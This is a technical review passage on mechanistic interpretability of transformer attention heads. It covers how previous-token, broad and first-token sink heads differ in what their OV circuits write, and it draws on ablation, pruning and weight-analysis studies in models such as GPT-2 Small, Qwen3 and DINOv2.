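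Xu did a similar experiment on three larger models, removing the eight or nine heads with the strongest previous-token patterns from each. Accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B. Removing random heads did not reduce accuracy in the first two models but lowered it to 1.3% in OLMoE, so the evidence there is weaker. The control figures are also identical to those for a separate test that removed only three or four heads, so the controls may not have matched the number of heads removed in the main test.

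Even so, inferring a new head's function from its pattern is a guess from base rates. It assumes that the head resembles others with the same pattern, and researchers learned what those heads do by removing them or tracing their outputs. Two previous-token heads in the same layer would get the same probability of feeding induction heads, even if only one of them did. The guess for the same pattern would also change if later experiments showed that such heads usually do something else.

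The base rate is also uncertain. Xu removed whole groups of heads, and a group can be essential even if some of its members contribute nothing. A previous-token head might not pass on the token's identity, which an induction head needs. The guess would also be wrong in some models. Fittschen and colleagues trained one on an artificial language of matching brackets, and it developed a few previous-token heads but no induction heads for them to feed.

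The guess depends partly on the head being early in the model, which can't be read from its attention pattern. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that the head with the sharpest previous-token pattern is L11H10, while two heads in layers 2 and 4 account for nearly all of the effect on the induction test. L11H10 is in a later layer, so its output can't reach either of them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also reports finding previous-token heads mainly in middle layers, so such heads are not always early.

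Even when a head's attention pattern correctly suggests one function, the head may have others. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected previous-token heads in the same three models by the same criterion and tested them on a different task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the right name. Removing the heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 in OLMoE 1B-7B. The previous-token pattern was a reasonable clue that each group supported induction, but not to whether the group would help or hinder the model on this task.

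## Heads that share a previous-token or broad pattern

Guessing a head's function from other heads with the same pattern works only if such heads do similar things. Researchers can check this inside a single model, because trained models often have several heads with nearly the same fixed pattern. In each of the three billion-parameter models discussed above, Xu counted 11 to 13 previous-token heads, using a looser threshold than in the removal experiments. If the pattern determined the function, the heads in such a group would write similar messages. Heads in the same layer give the fairest comparison because they receive the same input. If their patterns also match, any difference between their messages must come from W_OV.

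### Several heads with one source of previous-token attention

Braun and colleagues found such a group in a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. They split each weight matrix into a sum of components, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. They trained the components so that the model needs as few as possible on any given text, and removing any combination of the others hardly changes the output. About 10,000 components had a role somewhere, and the model needs an average of 205 at each position.

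A component can span all the heads in a layer. In layer 1, the largest query component matters on 96.7% of tokens and the largest key component on 99.8%, so neither depends much on content. Together they add an amount to the attention scores that is large for recent tokens and small or negative for distant ones. This holds in L1H1, the model's clearest previous-token head, and in other heads of the layer.

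When Braun and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component in the layer had no distinguishable effect. On individual texts, subtracting only this pair's contribution to the scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. This is strong evidence that the heads' previous-token attention has a common cause. Only L1H4 seems to have no part in it. The heads' full patterns still differ, because L1H1 puts more of its attention on the previous token than the others do.

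### Comparing what the heads read and write

To find out whether these heads also carry the same information, Braun and colleagues compared their OV circuits. W_OV is a 768 × 768 matrix in this model, but its rank is at most 128, so each head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream. They built two matrices from each head's W_OV. With vectors written as rows, these are:

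M_read = W_OV W_OVᵀ

M_write = W_OVᵀ W_OV

M_read records which directions the head reads and how strongly, and M_write does the same for the directions it writes. The similarity of heads a and b is the cosine of the angle between their matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

S = Σ_ij (M_a)_ij (M_b)_ij / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

S is 1 if the two heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if every direction one head reads is at right angles to every direction the other reads. S works the same way for the directions the heads write.

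Unrelated heads don't score zero, because two 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap a little by chance. Braun and colleagues calculated how much to expect when each M comes from a k × d matrix of independent random numbers, with k = 128 and d = 768. The diagonal of M then sums to about kd, and its squared length ‖M‖² is about kd(d + k + 1). Since M favours no direction on average:

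E[S] ≈ (1/d) · (kd)² / (kd(d + k + 1)) = k / (d + k + 1) = 128/897 ≈ 0.143

A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. For the main comparison, the researchers gave more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary more. No formula exists for that case, so they simulated the baseline.

The heads' reading similarities were close to the random baseline or slightly below it, and their writing similarities were close to it or slightly above. Braun and colleagues call these effects very weak. They tentatively conclude that the heads read from distinct subspaces, but they are not fully consistent about writing. In one place they describe the written subspaces as slightly less distinct, and in another they say that the heads mostly write to different ones. L1H1 and L1H2 were an exception because their complete W_OV matrices were more similar than random ones, although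 they seemed to write to quite different subspaces.

The caution applies to whether the heads overlap less than chance, which would suggest that they have specialised. Even chance-level overlap is informative about whether the attention pattern determines what information a head moves, because attending to the same source has not made these heads' OV circuits much more alike than random matrices. This evidence is modest, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and even unrelated heads could therefore have a high weighted similarity. Each head also uses a single W_OV for everything it attends to, so the differences between heads might come from their other behaviours.

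The measure also misses some large differences. In the toy model with "red" and "blue", the identity matrix, its negative and the matrix that swaps the two coordinates all have the identity as both M_read and M_write. Any two of them therefore have a similarity of 1, even though the first promotes the token it read, the second suppresses that token and the third promotes the other one. High overlap therefore wouldn't show that two messages match, although low overlap does show that they differ.

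Heads in the same layer also attend to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries in the text. For this behaviour, Braun and colleagues list the five value components and five output components that align best with each head. Two value components appear in the list for all six heads. One is active on punctuation and symbols, and the other separates function words from content words. But none of L1H1's five output components appears in any other head's list. According to labels that a language model wrote, these include components for names and citations, line starts and the insides of parentheses. So the heads read some of the same information at these boundaries, but L1H1 appears to write it in different directions.

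### A baseline for what a head writes

GPT-2 Small allows a clearer contrast, because researchers can say in words what some of its heads write. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built a prediction of each head's message that uses only which tokens are in the text and ignores their order. It relies on two averages over a large collection of text:

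- w_st is the average attention that a token of type s gives to type t when t is present. A type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October".
- μ_t is the average of x_j W_OV over all occurrences of type t.

If each type occurs only once in a text, the predicted message at a position with token s is:

ẑ = Σ_t â_t μ_t, where â_t = w_st / Σ_u w_su

Both sums run over the types in the text. Adler and colleagues call this a mean-field prediction, because it replaces the head's behaviour on a particular text with its average behaviour.

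The prediction is a baseline and would be a poor substitute for the real heads. Using it in place of every head in GPT-2 Small raised the loss on ordinary web text by 2.36, which makes the correct next token about ten times less likely. On repeated random sequences, where the model depends on its induction heads, the loss rose by 9.19.

The deviation score measures how far a head departs from this baseline. For each type s, Adler and colleagues averaged the head's real messages over all positions where s was the current token, and did the same for the predicted messages. They then subtracted the mean over all types from both averages and compared directions:

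deviation(s) = 1 − cos(average message, average prediction)

A head's score is the mean of this quantity over types. The score is 0 when the predicted direction is always correct, and around 1 when it is unrelated to the correct direction.

Because the averaging comes first, a previous-token head can get a low score even when the prediction is bad on every text. The head attends to one token, while the prediction spreads attention over all the tokens present. But these errors cancel out over many texts. For example, the head's average message at "York" is a blend of the tokens that usually come before "York", mostly "New", and the average prediction contains roughly the same blend.

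### Heads that look one position back

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small using two million tokens of web text. Rankings from two separate halves of the text were almost identical. These are the scores of six heads with previous-token or broad patterns:

| Head | Where it mainly attends | Deviation score | Rank (1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H2 | One position back | 0.411 | 2 |
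| L1H10 | Broadly | 0.341 | 7 |
| L2H5 | One position back | 0.098 | 130 |
| L2H3 | One position back | 0.093 | 131 |
| L0H8 | Broadly | 0.091 | 132 |
| L1H0 | One position back | 0.088 | 133 |

The descriptions of the patterns are approximate. Adler and colleagues write that L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 always attend one position back, but on repeated random tokens they measured only 18%, 30% and 33% of these heads' attention there, respectively. The patterns might be sharper on ordinary text. L1H2 usually attends to the previous token but sometimes looks slightly further back.

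To find out what L1H2 writes, the researchers subtracted its average message for the current token type from each of its messages and looked at the variation that remained. A linear function of the position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token's embedding explained 67% of this variation, compared with at most 13% in the layer-1 heads that do not write position. L1H2's message therefore mostly encodes position in the text, which leaves at most a third of the variation for anything else, including the identity of the previous token.

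L1H2's message keeps changing as the position goes from 8 to 191. A message that encoded the distance between the two tokens would hardly change, because L1H2 nearly always reads from about the same distance.

The residual stream already contains the position vector, so Adler and colleagues checked whether L1H2 was just amplifying that signal. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the variation in GPT-2's position vectors over this range, but only 5% of the variation in L1H2's positional output lies in those directions. L1H2 is therefore writing a second position code in a new part of the residual stream, and nearly all of that code fits in two dimensions. The researchers suggest that later heads can read this code without also picking up information about tokens. This is their interpretation, though removing the code from the heads that write it does make the model's predictions slightly worse.

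L1H0 and L1H2 are in the same layer and have similar patterns, but they are at opposite ends of the ranking. The evidence about L1H2 is good because it comes from a direct analysis of its output. L1H0's message is less certain. Its low score means that token types predict its average message well, as expected if it passed on the previous token's identity. But passing on that token's part of speech could also give a low score.

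A high score can also be misleading. The score compares only directions, so a small mismatch could produce a high score for a head whose average message barely varies with token type. For L1H2, the position analysis is therefore better evidence than the score.

### Tagging tokens for a later lookup

The ranking separates heads that are thought to work together. Three induction heads, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, are in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that Adler and colleagues pair with them are near the bottom. Among the heads that handle sentences like the one about Mary and John, those that copy the right name into the prediction rank high, while those that attend to earlier copies of the current token rank low.

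Adler and colleagues suggest that looking something up in a text takes two steps. Early heads first apply the same rule at every position, for example by tagging each token with the one before it. A later head, such as an induction head, then uses the tags to find the relevant information. The model has to write each tag before the token that will use it appears, when it is not yet clear which tags will be useful. It therefore has to tag every token, which a content-independent pattern does.

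This is a plausible explanation of why a model would have such heads, but it doesn't help us recognise them. L1H2 also applies the same rule everywhere, yet it has the second-highest score. Heads with other functions can score low too. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the fifteen lowest-scoring heads are among those that respond most strongly to the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. Previous-token heads also score low partly because the method averages the messages before comparing them. Adler and colleagues call the two-step account a hypothesis, and we can't tell from a ranking of individual heads which heads use which tags.

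### Broad heads that write different things

L1H10 is a broad head that writes position. It can attend to tokens from 0 to 161 positions back, and the position vector explains 66% of the variation in its messages for a given token type. The distance to the attended token explains only 26% and adds nothing once position is included.

A head that averages over many positions can still encode the current position. Suppose a head attends equally to positions 1 to i. The average of these position numbers is (i + 1)/2, so it is 5 at position 9 and 50 at position 99. The average of the position vectors also changes with i, whatever the words are. If W_OV keeps the positional part of the average and discards the rest, the head's output encodes how far into the text the current token is.

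Broad heads in the layer before L1H10 do something quite different. Gibson studied six of them in GPT-2 Small (L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10), whose patterns are roughly a positional kernel multiplied by a token-dependent factor. Two simplifications make it possible to study what the six heads write together. Their kernels are similar enough to replace with a single kernel p_j. Each head's softmax denominator also averages over so many tokens that it doesn't change much from text to text, so Gibson took its value from one "calibration text". The heads' combined effect on the input of a neuron in the first MLP is then approximately a weighted sum over the tokens t_j:

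effect ≈ Σ_j p_j g(t_j), where g(t) = Σ_h c_h(t) (m_h(t) · n) / D_h

Here m_h(t) is what head h writes for token t, n is the neuron's vector of input weights, c_h(t) is the token-dependent factor and D_h is the fixed denominator. A token with a large positive g raises the neuron's input wherever the token occurs in the surrounding text, and one with a large negative g lowers it.

Gibson computed g for the whole vocabulary, with "the" as the current token halfway through the model's context window. The neurons with the largest effects, at least 100 of them, tended to respond to recognisable properties of the text. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-valued tokens include "UK", "favour", "centre" and "programme", and its lowest include "program", "color" and "defense". This neuron had not been active on the calibration text, so the model's weights were enough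 to find it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

To test the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and measured the six heads' actual contributions to these neurons. The approximation's median correlation with the measured contributions was 0.95, and it typically left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It does worse on texts with an unusual share of very common words. On the Bible, it consistently underestimated the heads' effect on the neuron for religious writing. Overall, the results are good evidence that the six heads together summarise the vocabulary of the surrounding text. They don't show what each head contributes, because the formula adds the heads' outputs together.

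So one broad head mainly writes position, while others summarise vocabulary. The deviation scores are consistent with this: L1H10 scores 0.341, while L0H8, one of Gibson's six, scores only 0.091. However, L1H10 is one layer later, so its input includes the first layer's output, and the difference in messages may not be due to W_OV alone. Gibson's method also could not have detected a message about position, because it gives every source token the current token's position vector and keeps the current position fixed. The first-layer heads might therefore write some positional information too.

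Researchers disagree about which heads are broad. Adler and colleagues classify L0H2 and L0H10, two of Gibson's six broad heads, as heads that attend to copies of the current token.

L1H2 and L1H10 are the opposite case, with different patterns but similar messages. The subspaces in which they write position have an overlap of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 expected by chance. About 85% of the variation in L1H10's positional output lies in L1H2's subspace. Sorting heads by pattern would put L1H2 with L1H0, while sorting them by message would put it with L1H10 and with three heads that write position while attending mainly to the first token.

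### Different messages can serve the same use

Two heads with different messages might still have the same function. In the model that Braun and colleagues studied, one head can carry at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Several previous-token heads could each pass on a different part of the previous token's vector and together act like one larger head. Braun and colleagues suggest this may be why the behaviour is spread over several heads. But each head might instead supply a different later component for a different purpose. The OV circuits could look the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

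Braun and colleagues make a similar point about the heads' attention to punctuation and line breaks. Knowing which brackets or list markers came earlier would obviously help a model close a bracket or continue a list. But they say understanding why the model carries this information forward would require knowing how later parts of the model use it.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that when GPT-2 Small reads "John went", the previous-token head L4H11 writes at "went" both that the previous token is a name and that it is a name like "John". An induction head later attends to "went" from the second "John". The two components that contributed most to this attention represented only "names" in the query and "token followed a name" in the key, and editing them removed the induction pattern entirely. The induction head therefore relied heavily on the more general fact, even though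 L4H11 also wrote the more specific one, which the head would use in the standard account of induction.

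## Heads that attend to the first token

Three of the position-writing heads in GPT-2 Small attend mainly to the first token. This token is a surprising source of information about position, because in a model with a BOS token the vector there is the same for every text. Some heads that attend to the first token are idle, and researchers often take the pattern as a sign of this, but other heads with much the same pattern affect the model's predictions.

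### Why heads park their attention there

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head always adds a weighted average of token values to the residual stream, even when no earlier token is relevant. Putting nearly all the attention on one position whose value is close to zero keeps this average small, and is easier than making the values cancel for every text.

The first position suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so a BOS token there always produces the same key, and a head just has to learn queries that match that key.

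Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how Llama and Qwen models make such a token easy to find. An early MLP writes extremely large numbers into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a handful of tokens, usually including the first. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes these numbers and the one in the second-to-last layer cancels them. Each layer in between rescales the vector by its length before reading it. The large coordinates determine nearly all of that length, so (1000, 2, −1) and (1000, −3, 4) both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0), and the rest of the token's vector is nearly lost. The large numbers help to create attention sinks but aren't essential, since the sinks remained when Sun and colleagues suppressed the numbers by changing how the model normalises its vectors.

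Let v_j = x_j W_OV be the value at position j after the output projection. A head's message then has two parts:

z_i = A_i1 v_1 + (1 − A_i1) Σ_{j>1} Ã_ij v_j, where Ã_ij = A_ij / (1 − A_i1)

The weights Ã_ij show how the head divides the rest of its attention. If v_1 is close to zero, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found for several models in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, only the second part matters, and 1 − A_i1 scales the message. With 90% of the attention on the first token, the message is a tenth of its full size.

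Two heads that both put an average of 90% of their attention on the first token can behave very differently. One might be nearly inactive everywhere, while the other is inactive on nine tokens out of ten and fully active on the tenth. An induction head that attends to the first token until it finds a match is of the second kind. If a head's pattern is content-independent, A_i1 is the same at position i in every text, so how active the head is at that position can't depend on the words.

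Some newer models give their heads another way to output almost nothing. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a learned gate. Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in either model, which supports the explanation that heads put spare attention on the first token. However, they note that the first token can still receive a lot of attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has the extra term in the denominator.

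### Idle heads and broadcasting heads

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that can produce the same pattern. In the first, called an adaptive NOP after the computer instruction that does nothing, the sink has a value vector near zero, so attending to it suppresses the head's output. In the second, called broadcast, the sink's value vector is of ordinary size, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink.

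They prove that a head whose attention is concentrated enough can't stay silent unless the sink's value is small. Suppose that every position in some set puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on position s, and that the head's message at each of them has length at most δ. Let V_max be the length of the longest value vector. Then:

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

The message is the sum of the sink's part, A_is v_s, and a remainder. The remainder has at most ε of the attention, so its length is at most ε V_max. Since the whole message has length at most δ, the sink's part has length at most δ + ε V_max. The length of the sink's part is also at least (1 − ε)‖v_s‖, and dividing by 1 − ε gives the bound.

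For example, let ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V_max = 5. The bound is (0.1 + 0.25) / 0.95 ≈ 0.37, so a head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token and writes almost nothing must have a first-token value less than a tenth as long as the longest one. A head with exactly the same attention pattern but a first-token value of length 5 would write a message of length at least 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5.

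The bound weakens quickly as attention spreads out. With 75% of the attention on the sink and the other numbers unchanged, the bound rises to 1.8. With 50%, it is 5.2, which is above V_max, so it rules nothing out.

Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to tell the mechanisms apart. The first is the length of the sink's value relative to other values. The second is the stable rank of the head's messages. If U is the matrix whose rows are the messages at different positions, then:

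stable rank = ‖U‖_F² / ‖U‖_2²

The numerator is the total squared size of the messages, and the denominator is the part that lies along their strongest common direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the messages are multiples of one vector and k if they are spread equally over k perpendicular directions. A short value suggests an idle head, while a value of normal length and a stable rank near 1 suggest broadcasting. Both measurements depend on W_OV, so neither can be computed from the attention pattern.

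### Testing the two mechanisms in small models

Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that require one mechanism or the other. In one task, a single head reads a sequence of 32 vectors and has to leave the vector unchanged at some positions and cancel it at others. The first vector is the same in every sequence, and the head can attend to it when no change is needed.

The trained head put 99.3% of its attention on the first vector when no output was needed, but only 1.2% when output was needed. The first vector's value had a length of 0.063, compared with an average of 7.87 for the others. Setting that value to zero left the model's error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500, and forcing the head to attend elsewhere raised it to 0.144. Attending to the first vector therefore let the head output almost nothing, although the same attention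 pattern could have produced a large output with a different value.

The other task requires broadcasting. A two-layer model with one head per layer has to find the vector that points furthest in a certain direction (the source) and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The source is in a different place each time, so the attention patterns depend on content. Both heads learned to attend to the source, which received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. Setting the source's value to zero raised the output error from 0.05 to 4.4 when done in the first layer and to 3.1 when done in the second.

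Both heads were necessary and had similar patterns, but only the second-layer head directly carried the vector that the model had to copy. Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value with the one from a different sequence and checked whether the model then added that sequence's vector instead. With the replacement in the second layer, it largely did, and the error relative to the new target fell from 1.91 to 0.23. With the replacement in the first layer, the error fell only to 1.87.

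### Both mechanisms in image models

The pretrained models in the study were all vision transformers. Each position holds either an image patch or a summary token called CLS, and every position can attend to every other. The sink is usually the CLS token in early layers and a patch in later ones.

The sinks in one of these models, DINOv2-G, formed two clusters. Most of those in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of idle heads. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and messages with a stable rank of about 1, which is the pattern predicted for broadcasting heads. Both clusters also appeared in a version of the model with four extra tokens, called registers, though most of the sinks had moved to the registers.

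Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final representation of the image. Zeroing the value had little effect for the apparently idle heads, but replacing it with an ordinary value or redirecting the attention was much more disruptive. Zeroing the value had a substantial effect for the apparently broadcasting heads. These results are good evidence that the two measurements identify heads with different roles.

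Replacing the sink's value with the one from another image changed the result much less than replacing it with an ordinary value. The broadcasting heads were therefore sending largely the same message for every image, unlike in the toy task, where the message depended on the input.

A language-model head that copied the BOS token's value to other positions with fixed weights would also produce the same output for every text. The results for image models don't establish how common such heads are in language models, where attention sinks are usually at the first token and positions can't attend to later tokens.

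### Are first-token heads idle in language models?

Sok, Yeom and colleagues argue in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) that these heads are mostly redundant. They gave each head a sink score, its average attention to the BOS token, and then removed the heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high score hardly ever changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a head with a low score had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence of a difference between individual heads, because the models could also do without most of the low-scoring ones.

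Removing many high-scoring heads at once is a harder test. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Accuracy also fell more when the models had to write out an answer. The table shows accuracy at a ratio of 12.5% on GSM8K (maths word problems) and HumanEval (programming).

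| Model | GSM8K, all heads | GSM8K, pruned | HumanEval, all heads | HumanEval, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2% | 26.3% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5% | 66.7% | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 44.5% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1% | 31.7% | 75.0% | 54.3% |

Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on the maths problems, so at least some of the removed heads had been contributing. This may be because Sok and colleagues measured the sink scores on MMLU. A head might contribute little when the model reads a multiple-choice question but more when it works through a calculation. The score is still useful for choosing which heads to prune, since Wanda-SP, a pruning method based on weights and activations, left Qwen3-4B with only 18.8% on GSM8K at the same ratio.

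Removing a head deletes everything it writes, including whatever it reads from other tokens. Fu and colleagues tested the first token's contribution separately by setting only its value to zero, in all heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B that put more than 75% of their attention on the first token on average. MMLU accuracy went from 75.42% to 75.46% in Qwen3-8B and stayed at 79.05% in Qwen3-14B. Averages over nine benchmarks hardly changed either. The first token's value seems dispensable in these heads, as the idle reading predicts.

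The result was different when they zeroed the first token's value in every head. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.3% on MMLU and from 75.0% to 61.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but barely changed on GSM8K. Qwen3-14B lost only about four points on MMLU. Fu and colleagues describe the overall effect as negligible, but the smaller model's 25-point loss on MMLU is substantial. Heads that attend less strongly to the first token evidently use its value for something, at least in the smaller model. This is compatible with the bound on the value's length, which allows a larger value when attention is less concentrated.

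Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value only after the model had processed the prompt and stored its keys and values. The change should affect only later computation, so that value might still matter while the model processes the prompt.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* gives more direct evidence against treating all such heads alike. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video and audio as well as text, and tested it on AVHBench. This benchmark checks whether audio leads a model to report sights that aren't there, or video leads it to report sounds that aren't there. Heads L15H3 and L24H10 have similar sink scores, 0.76 and 0.78, but removing L15H3 improved the overall result by 1.36%, while removing L24H10 worsened it by 3.91%. Removing L16H14, which has a higher score of 0.88, worsened the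 result by 2.68%.

These are a few examples from a large set of removals, and some of the contrast could be due to chance. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's value must contain functional information. Removing whole heads doesn't establish this, because L24H10 still gives about 22% of its attention to other tokens, and the useful part of its output might come from them. The safer conclusion is that a high sink score doesn't show that a head is redundant.

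Yoo and colleagues also intervened on the sink's key. Zeroing its largest coordinate moved most of the attention away from the sink, and accuracy on two video benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. But accuracy would fall even if the heads were idle, because they would have to read ordinary tokens instead of the sink. Redirecting attention had the same kind of effect on the idle head in the toy model. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model uses information from the sink.

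In another experiment, Yoo and colleagues tilted the heads' outputs at other positions towards the sink's value. Scores on the three parts of AVHBench rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and the heads attended less to the sink. The researchers suggest that the value acts as a shared bias, and that the heads attend less to the sink because the model already supplies this bias directly. The score gains are too small to be strong evidence for this.

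### Writing position with a constant value

The three heads in GPT-2 Small show how a head can send information while attending mainly to a token that never changes. In L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, the BOS token is the main target of attention at 90–100% of positions. Adler and colleagues found that these heads encode position in how much attention they give it:

1. The value at the BOS token, v_1, is the same at every position and in every text.
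2. Because of GPT-2's position vectors, the query at position i contains information about i.
3. The score for the BOS token therefore depends on i, and so does the attention weight A_i1.
4. The message includes A_i1 v_1, so its size along the direction of v_1 changes with i.

Suppose v_1 is (2, 0) and a head gives the BOS token 90% of its attention near the start of a text and 60% near the end. If we ignore the other tokens' contributions, the head's message shrinks from (1.8, 0) to (1.2, 0). A later head could estimate the position in the text from the first coordinate, even though both messages come from the same token.

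The real attention weights on the BOS token vary smoothly with position. A linear function of the position vector explains 99.6% of the variance in L1H3's attention to the token, 93.5% in L1H8's and 91.1% in L2H7's. L1H3 and L1H8 attend to it less as the text goes on, while L2H7 attends to it more.

This gate is only part of what the heads do. Attention to the BOS token alone explains 36%, 23% and 41% of the variation in their messages for a given token type, while the position vector explains 61–65%. The heads also attend somewhat to nearby tokens, and how they distribute that attention also changes with position. Together, these effects produce a nearly two-dimensional code. As position increases, one coordinate moves steadily in one direction and the other follows an arc.

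To test whether the model uses this code, Adler and colleagues removed it from the outputs of all five position-writing heads, including L1H2 and L1H10. The average loss rose by 0.0117, which makes the correct next token about 1% less likely. Removing the same directions from other heads in layer 1 raised the loss by only 0.0003, and removing random directions raised it by 0.0011. Removing the code raised the loss most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028, and had almost no effect on punctuation. Attention patterns changed most in layer 2, which suggests that heads there read the code. These results are good evidence that the code has a small but specific use, but they don't show how much the three first-token heads contribute.

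The attention patterns of these heads are still close to content-independent, because the first column changes gradually from row to row but hardly at all from text to text. A sink score averages over positions, so it would hide the change from row to row. Someone who examined the column itself could guess that the head writes position. But a head with the same column would write almost nothing along v_1 if v_1 were near zero, so the guess also needs evidence from the head's values and from the parts of the model that read its output.

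Adler and colleagues found no similar group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to RoPE, which puts position into the queries and keys but not into the values. That explains why Gemma would lack heads like L1H2 and L1H10, which read position from the values of ordinary tokens. It is a less complete explanation for the missing gates, since a gate doesn't need position in the values. Even if a head gave every token except BOS the same score, its attention to BOS would fall as the number of competing tokens grew:

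A_i1 = c / (c + i − 1)

Here c is the exponential of the BOS token's advantage in score. With c = 100, the BOS token gets 91% of the attention at position 11 and 50% at position 101. A model with RoPE could therefore develop the same kind of gate, even though Adler and colleagues did not find one in Gemma.

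## Reading the head's output weights

Researchers had to look at what first-token heads write to tell the idle ones from the broadcasting ones. What a head writes depends on W_OV, which researchers can also study without running the model on any text. This is difficult because W_OV in GPT-2 Small is a table of 590,000 unlabelled numbers.

### Why W_O is not enough

It might seem natural to read the output projection W_O by itself, because it is the last step before the residual stream. But W_O acts on the head's value vectors, and their coordinates have no fixed meaning. Take any invertible matrix R of the right size and change the two matrices like this:

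W_V′ = W_V R and W_O′ = R⁻¹ W_O

Replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹ W_O leaves every message the same, because W_V R R⁻¹ W_O = W_V W_O. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states this as a lemma and concludes that only the product W_V W_O can be recovered from the head's output.

In the toy model with "red" and "blue", suppose W_V and W_O are both the identity matrix, so the head copies what it reads. If R is minus the identity, both matrices become minus the identity. The head still copies, but anyone who looked only at W_O would conclude that it suppresses what it reads.

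The size of W_O isn't fixed either, because multiplying W_V by 10 and dividing W_O by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged. The query and key weights can be rescaled in the same way. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, did this in a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The model's predictions stayed the same, but the gradients of its weights changed, and some pruning methods use those gradients to rank heads. In the most extreme of 14 tests, pruning removed 22 heads from each version of the model, and four of the 22 differed. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%.

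W_O alone determines which subspace of the residual stream the head can write to, since multiplying by R⁻¹ only mixes the rows of W_O with each other, but it doesn't determine which vector in that subspace corresponds to which token.

Some newer models, such as Llama 3.1, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one value matrix, W_V. Multiplying the shared W_V by R then requires the same compensating R⁻¹ in the output matrix, W_O, of every head in the group, so differences between these output matrices are meaningful. If one head's W_O is minus another's, the two heads write opposite vectors for the same source token. Working out which of them copies still requires W_V.

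### From weights to tokens

The entries of W_OV are also hard to interpret on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change the entries of W_OV. They therefore connect W_OV to tokens at both ends:

M = E W_OV U

The embedding matrix E has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix U converts the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Any rotation cancels out in the product M. M_st is the amount that attending fully to token s adds to the score of token t, if the source position holds only the embedding of s and the head's output goes directly to U.

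Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the prediction. If a row is (3, 5), the head raises the second token's probability relative to the first's, even though both entries are positive.

For a small example, suppose a model has four tokens. The first coordinate of each token's vector is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. So "cat" is (1, −1), "cats" is (1, 1), "dog" is (−1, −1) and "dogs" is (−1, 1). A token's score is the dot product of the message with the token's own vector. The table shows the row of M for "cat" with four different OV matrices:

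| W_OV | Message | cat | cats | dog | dogs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Promotes the token the head read |
| Minus identity | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Suppresses the token the head read |
| Keep only the second coordinate | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Promotes singulars |
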